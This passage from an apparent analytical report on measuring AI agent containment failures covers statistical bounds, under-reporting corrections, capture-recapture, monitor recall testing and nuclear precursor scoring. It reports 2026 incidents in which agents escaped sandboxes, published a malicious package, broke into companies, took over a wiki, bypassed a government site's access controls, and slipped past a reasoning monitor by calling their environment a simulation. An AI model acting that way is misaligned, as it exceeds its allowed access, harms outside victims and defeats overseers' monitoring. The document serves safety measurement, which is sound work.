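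A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, sets *a* to 1 instead of 0.5. This raises the posterior mean by 5% after ten failures and by 14% after three. After no failures, it doubles the mean from 0.5/*n* to 1/*n*, so two analysts who both try to be neutral can get estimates that differ by a factor of two.

A strong prior changes the estimate far more than a weak one does. Suppose a developer's prior is equivalent to having seen one failure in a million runs. After three incidents in 141,006 runs, the posterior mean is 4 / 1,141,006, or about 1 in 285,000. This is seven times lower than with the Jeffreys prior, because the prior's million imagined runs outweigh the real ones. Under this prior, the chance of seeing three or more incidents was only 0.2%, which is a reason to question the prior before combining it with the data.

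### Conservative Bayesian inference

An expert may be able to justify one or two beliefs about a failure rate, but rarely a full probability distribution. Researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability in London developed conservative Bayesian inference for such cases. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and, of all the priors that fit those beliefs, uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

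Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Their assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and wants to claim that it is below some less demanding limit *p*. After *n* clean runs, the worst prior has only two points. It puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and all the doubt just above *p*, where clean runs take longest to refute it. The confidence in the claim is then

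C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose an evaluator wants to claim a containment failure rate below 1 in a million with 95% confidence, and the sandbox was designed to achieve 1 in 10 million. Solving for *n* gives:

| Prior confidence that the sandbox meets its goal | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| Rule of three, no prior | 3.0 million |

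Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor starts 90% sure that the car meets a design goal of one hundredth of the human death rate, and 476 million if the assessor starts only 10% sure. This prior can never support a rate below the design goal, however many miles the car drives without a death.

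The worst-case prior also depends on the question. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, consider the probability that a system fails on its next use. Suppose an expert has doubt *x* that the failure probability is below *y*. Before any testing, the worst case assigns all that doubt to certain failure, so the probability of failure on the next use is *x + y − xy*. An expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000 therefore gets a figure slightly above 1%, nearly all of it from the doubt. After fifty uses without failure, the figure falls to about 1 in 1,750. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the related problem of estimating the probability that a system survives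 many future uses. They stress that a prior that is conservative for one of these questions may not be conservative for another.

Once failures occur, the method can become extremely pessimistic. Suppose an evaluator was 90% sure, before July 2026, that the rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000, and then saw three incidents in 141,006 runs. The Jeffreys prior gives over 99.9% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The formula that Zhao and colleagues derive for records with failures also needs a floor, the lowest rate that any system could achieve. It gives 91% confidence with a floor of 1 in a million, but only about 1% with a floor of 1 in 10 million. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at the floor. Three incidents would be nearly impossible at the lower floor, so they become strong evidence for a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher. The evaluator needs to state more beliefs, such as how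 likely the rate is to be close to the floor.

These calculations all assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, instead use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. They find that, in some cases, an assessor should be less confident after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. A long clean streak may mean that the system is reliable, or that outcomes come in long streaks and a bad one has not started yet. A few isolated failures are evidence against the second explanation. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because a long enough clean record lowers their confidence. A sandbox that is either sealed or open for a whole campaign is an extreme case, since a thousand clean runs may provide little more evidence than the first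 few.

### The limit on demonstrating very low rates

To claim a failure rate below 1 in a million with 95% confidence, from testing alone, an evaluator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) = 2,995,731

runs without a failure. That is 21 times the number of runs in Anthropic's July review. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million runs, and a second raises it to 6.3 million.

This arithmetic became well known in aviation, where some flight-control systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would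 still give a very imprecise estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for a period *t₀* without failure has a probability of *t₀ / (t₀ + t)* of surviving a further period *t*. After 141,006 failure-free runs, there would be an even chance of a failure in the next 141,006 and only a 12% chance that the next million would all be failure-free. A stronger prior helps only if the assessor is already confident in the system before seeing the data. For example, an assessor who believes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have believed almost exactly that at the start.

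Running three million tests is more feasible for AI agents than flying a billion hours is for aircraft. If each run took 10 hours and 10,000 agents worked at once, the test would last 125 days. OpenAI's ExploitGym batch launched tens of thousands of agents, so the scale is realistic. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. They argued that as the statistical obstacle shrinks, other doubts become the main concern, such as whether the test equipment works and can recognise a failure.

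Those doubts are serious for AI agents because the 125-day test would have to use one unchanged model and tasks like those it will later receive, and developers may replace the model before the test ends. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task, warns that such limits depend on assumptions that audits do not test. Industrial standards do not resolve this problem either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category of software, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

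### Whether evidence about design can carry part of the claim

The usual reply is that engineers don't rely on testing alone, because they also know how they built a system and what barriers surround it. Suppose a sandbox has two barriers, and testers show that each fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, which takes about 3,000 attempts per barrier without a failure. If the barriers fail independently, both fail together less than once in a million attempts. Showing this by testing the whole sandbox would take about three million attempts instead of 6,000.

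The saving holds only if the failures are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) examines a system in which three separately written programs vote on each decision, and each program fails once in a million executions. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the failures are independent, but its failure probability could be as high as about 1% per hour if they are not. Proving independence by experiment requires measuring how often two programs fail together, which is as rare as the event the testers could not measure in the first place.

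Even a small overlap in the causes of failure makes the sandbox estimate much too low. If 1% of the first barrier's failures have a cause that also disables the second, joint failures occur about once in 100,000 attempts, ten times the claimed rate. The 2026 incidents included overlaps of this kind. Anthropic lists precautions that it or its partner could have taken, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them. A single misunderstanding between the companies could defeat safeguards at both, because it left both unaware that the machines were online. An agent can also create an overlap, because it may keep looking for a way through after a barrier stops it.

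A good record with earlier systems adds less confidence in a new one than one might expect. If a team's method has produced a properly sealed environment ten times out of ten, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next environment is sealed at 11/12, or 92%. A clean record also provides weaker evidence in a new setting if the assessor is unsure that the setting is as safe as the old one. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the safety claim there. An assessor who is certain that a second city is no more dangerous needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that the benefit of an old record levels off.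 With 200 clean trials in the new setting, increasing the old record from zero to 1,000 trials raises confidence only from 84% to 90%.

Regulators have nonetheless relied on design evidence for real safety decisions when the required reliability was modest. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down was meant to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence about its design and production supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted that figure on the design evidence, and later testing supported it. The argument worked because the backup lowered the reliability required of the software to a level that testers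 could check.

Simplicity can also help because an expert may be able to argue that a very simple barrier has no faults at all, rather than only rare ones. If an expert is 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses, the worst-case chance of failure that Bishop and colleagues calculate after 1,000 clean uses is about 1 in 1,900. If the expert is instead 90% sure that the system has no faults, the figure improves to about 1 in 26,000. An expert could plausibly believe this of a computer with no network hardware. But such an argument applies to the system as described, and the description may be wrong. Anthropic's machines, for example, were described as having no internet access.

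For open paths, evaluators can check that description directly. If, hypothetically, one in ten of Anthropic's reviewed runs had a live connection, runs with an open path failed about once in 2,350 times. To keep the overall rate below 1 in a million, operators could then leave no more than one environment in 425 open, assuming that each has a similar number of runs. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,275 environments that inspectors have probed from the inside and found sealed. Allowing for the uncertainty in a rate based on six failures raises the number to about 2,800, but inspecting that many environments is still far easier than completing three million clean runs.

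No similar shortcut exists for the other kinds of failure. An inspection would not have revealed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory, and in AISI's test the connection was open on purpose. An operator can limit the harm from such failures while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping for self-driving cars, in which a small early deployment limits the risk and each failure-free period justifies a somewhat larger deployment. An AI developer could expand an agent's access in the same way, as long as the agent and its barriers stayed the same between stages.

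## Correcting for failures that were not detected or not reported

An exact interval accounts for chance variation but not for failures missing from the count. A containment failure enters the public record only if someone detects it and it is then reported publicly. Often one of these steps doesn't happen, so the published count is usually lower than the true one.

### Two filters between a failure and the record

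Suppose agents complete *n* runs with a failure rate of λ per run. Each failure has a detection probability *d* and, once detected, a reporting probability *r*. If failures follow a Poisson distribution and pass these two filters independently of one another, the published count also follows a Poisson distribution, with

expected published count = λ × n × d × r

Statisticians call this thinning. The count carries information only about the product of λ, *d* and *r*, not about each of them. In a million runs, three very different hypothetical situations all produce an average of four published failures:

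| True failure rate | Detection probability | Reporting probability | Expected failures | Expected published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250,000 | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 40% | 20 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 100 | 4 |

Any given published count has the same probability in all three situations, so no statistical method can tell them apart from the count alone. More runs would not help, because the expected published count would still be the same in every row. With ten million runs, it would be 40.

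If *d* and *r* are known from other evidence, dividing the published count by both corrects for the missing failures. If one failure in five is both detected and published, three published incidents suggest 15 real ones, and the exact interval of 0.62 to 8.77 expected incidents becomes 3.1 to 44. The same division applies to the upper bound on the rate when no failures have been published. After 100,000 runs without a published failure, the rule of three puts the rate below 1 in 33,000 if every failure would have been published, but only below 1 in 3,300 if one in ten would have been.

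Some failures are also much easier to detect than others, so the record can mislead about what failures are like as well as how many there are. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point on his blog, thezvi, about models that left their sandboxes largely to tell people they had finished a task. Those escapes were easy to notice, but an agent that escapes for another reason may never be found out. A similar doubt applies to METR's catalogue of 44 cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR notes that no agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But if an agent had erased the evidence, the case would probably not have reached the catalogue.

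### Evidence on how much is missing

Victims do not reliably notice intrusions. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed, but two cases are weak evidence. Even if victims noticed 75% of intrusions, there would be a 6% chance that both missed theirs. The sample is also biased, because if a victim had noticed and complained, the incident might have become known before Anthropic's search found it.

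A victim that notices an attack may not learn that an AI agent was behind it. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, according to Anthropic, but this did not lead anyone to Claude. Hugging Face likewise announced its break-in before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. Without Anthropic's and OpenAI's own records, people might have mistaken both attacks for ordinary hacking.

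Developers have those records but often find the failures in them late. Forlini reports that OpenAI added four cases from June to its disclosures page in October, and that the company did not know about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The automated grader that assessed the results did not consistently flag the behaviour.

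Delays in finding failures make recent months look safer than they were. Anthropic's January incident took seven months to find. If other failures take as long to find, a record compiled in October could still be missing some from as early as March.

The best-documented gap in reporting, as opposed to detection, involves DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there from OpenAI's agents. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. We can't tell from the number of posts how many runs were involved.

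OpenAI already knew about the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, however, said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the wiki case an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already shared. It said it had handled Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it publicly the day after contacting the victim. On either account, the probability that the wiki incident would be reported depended on a decision inside the company. Forlini reports that OpenAI later called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

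Public databases of AI incidents try to fill such gaps by collecting cases from news reports and volunteers. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, checked one of them against a mandatory register. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must file reports with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Abraham and colleagues divided the life cycle of a type of incident into six phases, inferred the phases for self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database alone, and compared the result with the Californian data. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

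κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa for the two sources was 0.062. If chance alone would have produced 30% agreement, for example, the two sources would have agreed 34% of the time.

This result does not give a value for *d* or *r*, because it comes from comparing phases rather than numbers of crashes. It does suggest that trends in a public database are poor evidence of trends in the underlying problem. Abraham and colleagues note that incident counts reflect deployment scale, reporting lag and media attention, among other things, as well as the true rate of harm. They also found a lasting increase in deepfake risk from March 2022, but had no mandatory register to check it against, and there is no such register for containment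 failures either.

Medical researchers have measured under-reporting directly by comparing the suspected side effects that doctors report to regulators with those found by closer monitoring of patients. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

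These percentages should not be applied to AI agents. A busy doctor has little reason to report a rash that is a known side effect of a drug, whereas a break-in by an AI agent is newsworthy. Developers can also search old transcripts for failures, while the evidence of a side effect may disappear when the patient recovers. But the reviews covered reporting systems that had existed for decades, which is a reason not to assume that a new, mostly voluntary system for AI captures most failures.

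### Multipliers

The simplest correction uses a group of failures for which both the true and the published numbers are known. Dividing the true number by the published number gives a multiplier for other published counts. If 6% of drug reactions are reported, each report represents about 17 reactions. The middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates gives multipliers from about 6 to 50.

For AI, an outside reviewer could estimate a multiplier by comparing a developer's internal log with the failures it has published. Suppose the log contains 30 containment failures, of which the developer has published 12. The multiplier is 2.5, so a second developer that has published eight failures would have an estimated 20. The exact 95% confidence interval for the published share runs from 23% to 59%, which puts the second developer's total between about 13 and 35. Allowing for chance variation in its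 count of eight would widen that range.

This calculation assumes that both developers publish the same share of their failures. A developer that lets a reviewer read its log is probably more open than one that refuses, so the multiplier is likely too low for the second developer. The multiplier also doesn't correct for undetected failures, since the log contains only failures that the developer noticed.

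Catalogues need a similar correction because their compilers choose which incidents to include. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests but included only 18 incidents from those tests in its catalogue, choosing the most interesting after a quick review. Cheating on a test is usually not a containment failure, but the example shows that a catalogue may leave out most of the cases its compilers know about.

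### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

If the first list has *n₁* cases, the second has *n₂* and *m* cases appear on both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is

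N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it cannot be calculated when there is none. Chapman's version reduces the problem by adding one to each number:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose two teams search the same transcripts independently. One finds eight failures and the other finds six, including three that both teams found. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 16, and Chapman's is about 15. Together the teams have found 11 different failures, so four or five are probably still undiscovered.

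Anthropic's searches look suitable for this method. The July search found three incidents, and a later search of a much wider set of transcripts found the same three plus one more. Lincoln-Petersen gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, and Chapman's formula gives (4 × 5 / 4) − 1 = 4. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero. Taken literally, these results would mean that Anthropic found every incident, with no uncertainty.

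The calculation is wrong because the lists are not independent. Both searches relied on AI readers. An agent did the July search, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in the later one. If such readers tend to overlook a certain kind of failure, it will be missing from both lists. Anthropic also designed the later search when it already knew about all four incidents. All four had involved unexpected internet access, and the first stage of the search screened for signs of such access.

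The size of the error depends on how much more often the second search finds a case that the first has found:

estimated total ≈ true total × (chance that the second search finds any case) / (chance that it finds a case the first found)

Suppose ten incidents occurred, and the second search found 40% of them overall but all of those on the first list. The estimated total would be four, or 40% of the true total. Anthropic's results would therefore look the same whether six incidents were still missing or none were.

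A useful second list would come from people using different evidence. Security companies see attacks from the target's side, and the Nightingale Collective worked from public edit histories. If a developer gave a third party its private list of affected websites before outside researchers published theirs, the overlap would help estimate how many sites were missing from both. The lists would still not be fully independent, since an agent that makes 17,000 public posts is easy for everyone to find. When both lists tend to include the same conspicuous cases, the estimate is too low and is best treated as a minimum.

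### What re-finding known cases can establish

Known cases can also be used to test a search. Its recall is the share of real failures that it finds. Anthropic's wider search re-identified all four known incidents. If its recall was *c*, the chance of this was *c*⁴, and setting that chance to 5% gives the lowest recall that the result leaves plausible:

c⁴ = 0.05, so c = 0.47

A perfect score on four cases shows only that recall is at least about 47%, at 95% confidence. If recall were 47%, the four incidents found would correspond to between eight and nine real ones.

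Even this bound is probably too favourable, because it assumes that the known incidents are a random sample of all incidents, when they are the ones that earlier methods could find. People who build a search are also likely to test it on the known cases and adjust it if it misses one, so a perfect score is weaker evidence that the search works well. Counting seven failed runs instead of four incidents would raise the bound to 65%, if the search re-found every run. But four of those runs involved attacks on the same company, so a reader that recognised one would probably recognise the others.

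Recall also depends on which transcripts the search includes. The July search missed the January incident because it left out the transcripts containing that incident, so a better reader would not have found it. The wider search could find a failure only if the transcript was among the 481 million, the first stage flagged it, and Claude recognised the failure. If each step had a 90% chance of success, given that the previous steps had succeeded, the overall recall would be 73%.

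A better test would use many more known cases. Evaluators could plant transcripts of simulated break-ins among the real ones without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds every planted case, the number planted determines how high a recall the test supports:

| Recall supported at 95% confidence | Planted cases needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 47% | 4 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
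| 99% | 299 |

Planted cases test only the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant, and a reader may treat a simulated break-in differently from a real one.

The second problem has already affected a monitor. Anthropic tested new offline monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although they caught the others. Mythos 5 had repeatedly and mistakenly described its environment as a simulation. This mistake helped it carry on with its attack and also led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

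Running such a monitor twice would not solve the problem. Two passes by a monitor with 70% recall would miss only 9% of failures if it missed them at random, but would still miss 30% if a certain kind of reasoning by the agent caused the misses. A second monitor that checked only network traffic, not the agent's reasoning, would be more likely to find the failures the first had missed.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of check on the monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, along with others they had not reported. Employee reports are a better test than cases that shaped the monitor's design, but the strength of the test depends on the number of reports. Flagging all of 10 reported interactions would support a recall of at least 74%, and flagging all of 50 would support at least 94%. Either figure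 would apply only to behaviour conspicuous enough for an employee to notice. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would again give an estimate of zero missed cases, because the monitor flagged every case that employees reported. Outside reviewers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

### Bounds when little can be assumed

If nobody can defend a particular detection probability, an analyst can still work out which failure rates are consistent with the evidence. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) include his bounds among the methods they consider suitable for analysing incident databases.

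The widest bounds assume nothing about the runs that nobody read. All of them might have failed, or none. If evaluators read a fraction *q* of the runs and find that a share *p* of those failed, then

q × p ≤ overall failure rate ≤ q × p + (1 − q)

AISI reviewed all 122 of its runs, so *q* is 1 and both bounds equal 8.2%, assuming that its reviewers recognised every failure. If they had read only half the runs and found the same share of failures, the bounds would be 4.1% and 54.1%. For Anthropic's wider search, in which Claude read about 2% of the transcripts, the upper bound is about 98%. A rate that high is implausible, but an analyst can rule it out only by making an assumption about the unread transcripts.

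The range narrows greatly under the mild assumption that transcripts without signs of internet access were no more likely to contain a break-in than transcripts with them. The overall rate then cannot exceed the rate among the flagged transcripts. If each of the seven failed runs counts as one transcript, the share of transcripts with a severe break-in is between 1 in 69 million and 1 in 1.3 million. If Claude recognised only 47% of the break-ins it read, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 620,000. These bounds do not account for chance variation and, like the rates they come from, do not apply to cybersecurity tests.

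The same approach works when an analyst can give only a range for the detection and reporting probabilities. In Bouke's audit, 20 incidents had effects outside the sanctioned scope. If we assume, for illustration, that the detection probability was between 30% and 90% and the reporting probability between 20% and 100%, the expected true number lies between 20 / (0.9 × 1) and 20 / (0.3 × 0.2), or roughly 22 to 333. If the published reports are accurate, at least 20 incidents happened whatever these probabilities were, but any upper limit depends entirely on an assumption about how many failures went undetected or unreported.

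### Why new reporting rules can raise the count

New reporting rules will change the number of published incidents even if agents behave as before. Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state. It also creates a hotline for reports from the public.

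Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents, had not yet taken effect when Wei and Heim wrote. A separate reporting duty in the Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how to meet it. According to The Next Web, the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, counted from when they become aware of the incident.

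On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the disclosure standard it had promised after the wiki case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI then aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or twelve if it needs minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, take longer. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The framework is voluntary, and containment failures will often fall into the slowest category because by definition they affect somebody outside the sanctioned set.

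Reporting deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident can make it more likely to report the incident, but not more likely to detect it. If a company never searches its old transcripts, it won't find the incidents in them, and no deadline will start. Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents or reporting them. Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines can deter reports to a regulator, and describe how American aviation avoided this. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, had NASA run its voluntary reporting system because NASA has no power over airlines and can promise anonymity.

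Suppose agents cause 100 failures in each of two years. In the first year, developers detect 30% of them and publish 20% of those, so the public learns of six. In the second year, better monitoring raises detection to 60% and new rules raise the share published to 80%, so the public learns of 48. The published count rises eightfold with no change in the number of failures. Even if the true number had fallen by half, the published count would have risen fourfold.

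OpenAI's disclosures page grew from six cases to 19 in the month after it opened, but most of the 19 dated from May or June. OpenAI has extended its misalignment monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and has blocked models from the live internet during both. The monitoring should increase detection and the block should reduce failures, so the page's future count could rise or fall.

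A broader definition of an incident has a similar effect. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would require developers to write a structured argument that a model does not endanger national security, then notify the government within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakens a claim in it. If a developer had claimed that a sandbox was sealed, a misconfiguration could count as an incident even if no agent had exploited the error. But the proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would leave out failures in tests of unreleased models.

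To compare years fairly, an analyst needs the date each failure happened as well as the dates it was discovered and published. If reporting rules have changed, the analyst can remove much of the effect by comparing only failures that would also have been reported under the old rules. Changes in detection are harder to correct for, but an operator that has kept its old transcripts can run the same search on old and new ones and compare the results.

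Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from more kinds of people. In American agriculture, reports of harm from pesticides come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments, among others. A similar system for AI would make more failures public at first, but it would also produce the separate, overlapping lists that capture-recapture needs.

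## How nuclear regulators score precursors of core damage

Finding more of the missing failures still leaves few to count. Nuclear regulators have long had the same problem, because reactors very rarely suffer core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to break down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) Accident Sequence Precursor programme scores lesser events, such as a power cut or a broken pump.

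The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a 1978 review of the first large study of reactor risk. The review recommended applying the study's methods to significant events as they occurred. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, an NRC inquiry concluded that somebody had to evaluate operating experience systematically across the industry.

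### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event, a disturbance to the plant such as a loss of grid power. The tree splits at each safety function that should deal with the disturbance, with one branch for success and one for failure. Every path ends in either a safe state or core damage, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along its branches.

A fault tree works backwards from a single failure to the smaller faults that could cause it. An OR gate means any one of the faults is enough, and an AND gate means all must occur. At the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996, a storm cut off outside power, and a breaker failed to connect an emergency generator that had started normally. In a fault tree for "no power from this generator", the generator and the breaker would sit under an OR gate. If the generator fails 4% of the time and the breaker 1%, the combined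 failure probability is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5%. The event tree then uses that figure as the failure probability at the branch for this generator.

### How an event gets its score

Federal rules require plant operators to report certain events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory screens each report against a list of criteria, such as the failure of a safety system or the loss of outside power, and discards about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest. A simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions shows that some of these events are minor.

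For the others, the analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant, made up of event trees and fault trees, to match what happened. The analyst marks equipment that failed as failed, but leaves equipment that worked at its usual failure probability, because it could have failed. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given the initiating event and the known failures.

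Suppose an invented plant has two emergency generators, each with a 5% chance of failing. If both fail after a loss of outside power, the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time to save the core. The normal probability of core damage after a loss of outside power is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000

If one generator really did fail during the event, its 0.05 becomes 1:

1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

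The score would be higher still if the two generators could share a fault. If there is a 20% chance that the second generator has the same defect as the first, its failure probability rises to 24% and the score rises to about 1 in 42.

A different calculation applies when equipment is out of order but no initiating event occurs. Suppose an inspector finds that one generator would not have worked for the past three months, and the plant loses outside power once in 40 years on average. The chance of losing power during those three months was 1 in 160. The score is the increase in the probability of core damage over that period:

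(1/160) × (0.005 − 0.00025) = 0.00003, or about 1 in 34,000

Analysts also look for faults that overlap in time. If two pumps were each out of order for three months, and the outages overlapped by six weeks, analysts score the six weeks with both pumps failed and the remaining periods separately.

The NRC counts a degraded condition as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. For an initiating event, the threshold is either 1 in a million or the modeled probability of core damage after a common type of serious shutdown at that plant, whichever is higher. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but did not qualify, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a precursor is "important" if it scores at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant"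 if it scores at least 1 in 1,000.

According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024, and screening removed 141 of them. Nine of the remaining 24 events were precursors. An inspection identified the year's tenth precursor, a generator failure for which no operator had filed a report.

The programme recorded 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, its lowest ten-year total. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list dates from 2002. In fiscal year 2025, the NRC found no event at a commercial nuclear plant that met the criteria for its report on abnormal occurrences, which covers significant precursors.

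### Turning scores into an accident rate

Suppose that precursors of type *j* occur at a rate λⱼ per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) and lead to core damage with probability *pⱼ*. If every accident begins with exactly one precursor, the accident rate is the sum of λⱼ × *pⱼ* over all types. An analyst who sees *nⱼ* precursors of type *j* in *T* reactor-years can estimate λⱼ as *nⱼ/T*. Each observed precursor then contributes its own score divided by *T*, so

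estimated accident rate = (sum of the scores of all observed precursors) / T

Here is an invented record of 500 reactor-years with five precursors and no accident:

| Precursor | Score |
|---|---|
| Outside power lost, one generator fails | 0.0200 |
| Cooling water supply lost, one backup pump fails | 0.0030 |
| Backup pump out of order for two months | 0.0010 |
| Relief valve sticks open, then closes | 0.0005 |
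| Generator out of order for one month | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.0250 |

The estimate is 0.025 / 500, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The rule of three, applied only to the absence of accidents, gives an upper bound of 1 in 167. The scores therefore add a lot of information, but all of it depends on the plant model being right.

The estimate also depends heavily on the largest score. If nobody had reported the first event, the estimate would have been a fifth as large. If precursors occur independently, the standard error of the total is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which here is 81% of the total.

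The real precursors also vary widely in seriousness. Hunter reports that two of the 74 recent ones, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. By the same formula, an estimate from all 74 is no more precise than one from about five equally serious events.

### The first study and the industry's objections

In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) applied the method to 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They selected 529 for detailed review, found 169 precursors, and gave 52 of them a score of roughly 1 in 1,000 or more. They estimated that core damage had occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years.

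The upper figure is the sum of the 52 scores divided by 432 reactor-years. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, list the scores, which show how much of the total came from three events:

| Event | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1.00 | 52% |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 20% |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 13% |
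| The other 49 events together | 0.30 | 15% |
| Total | 1.94 | 100% |

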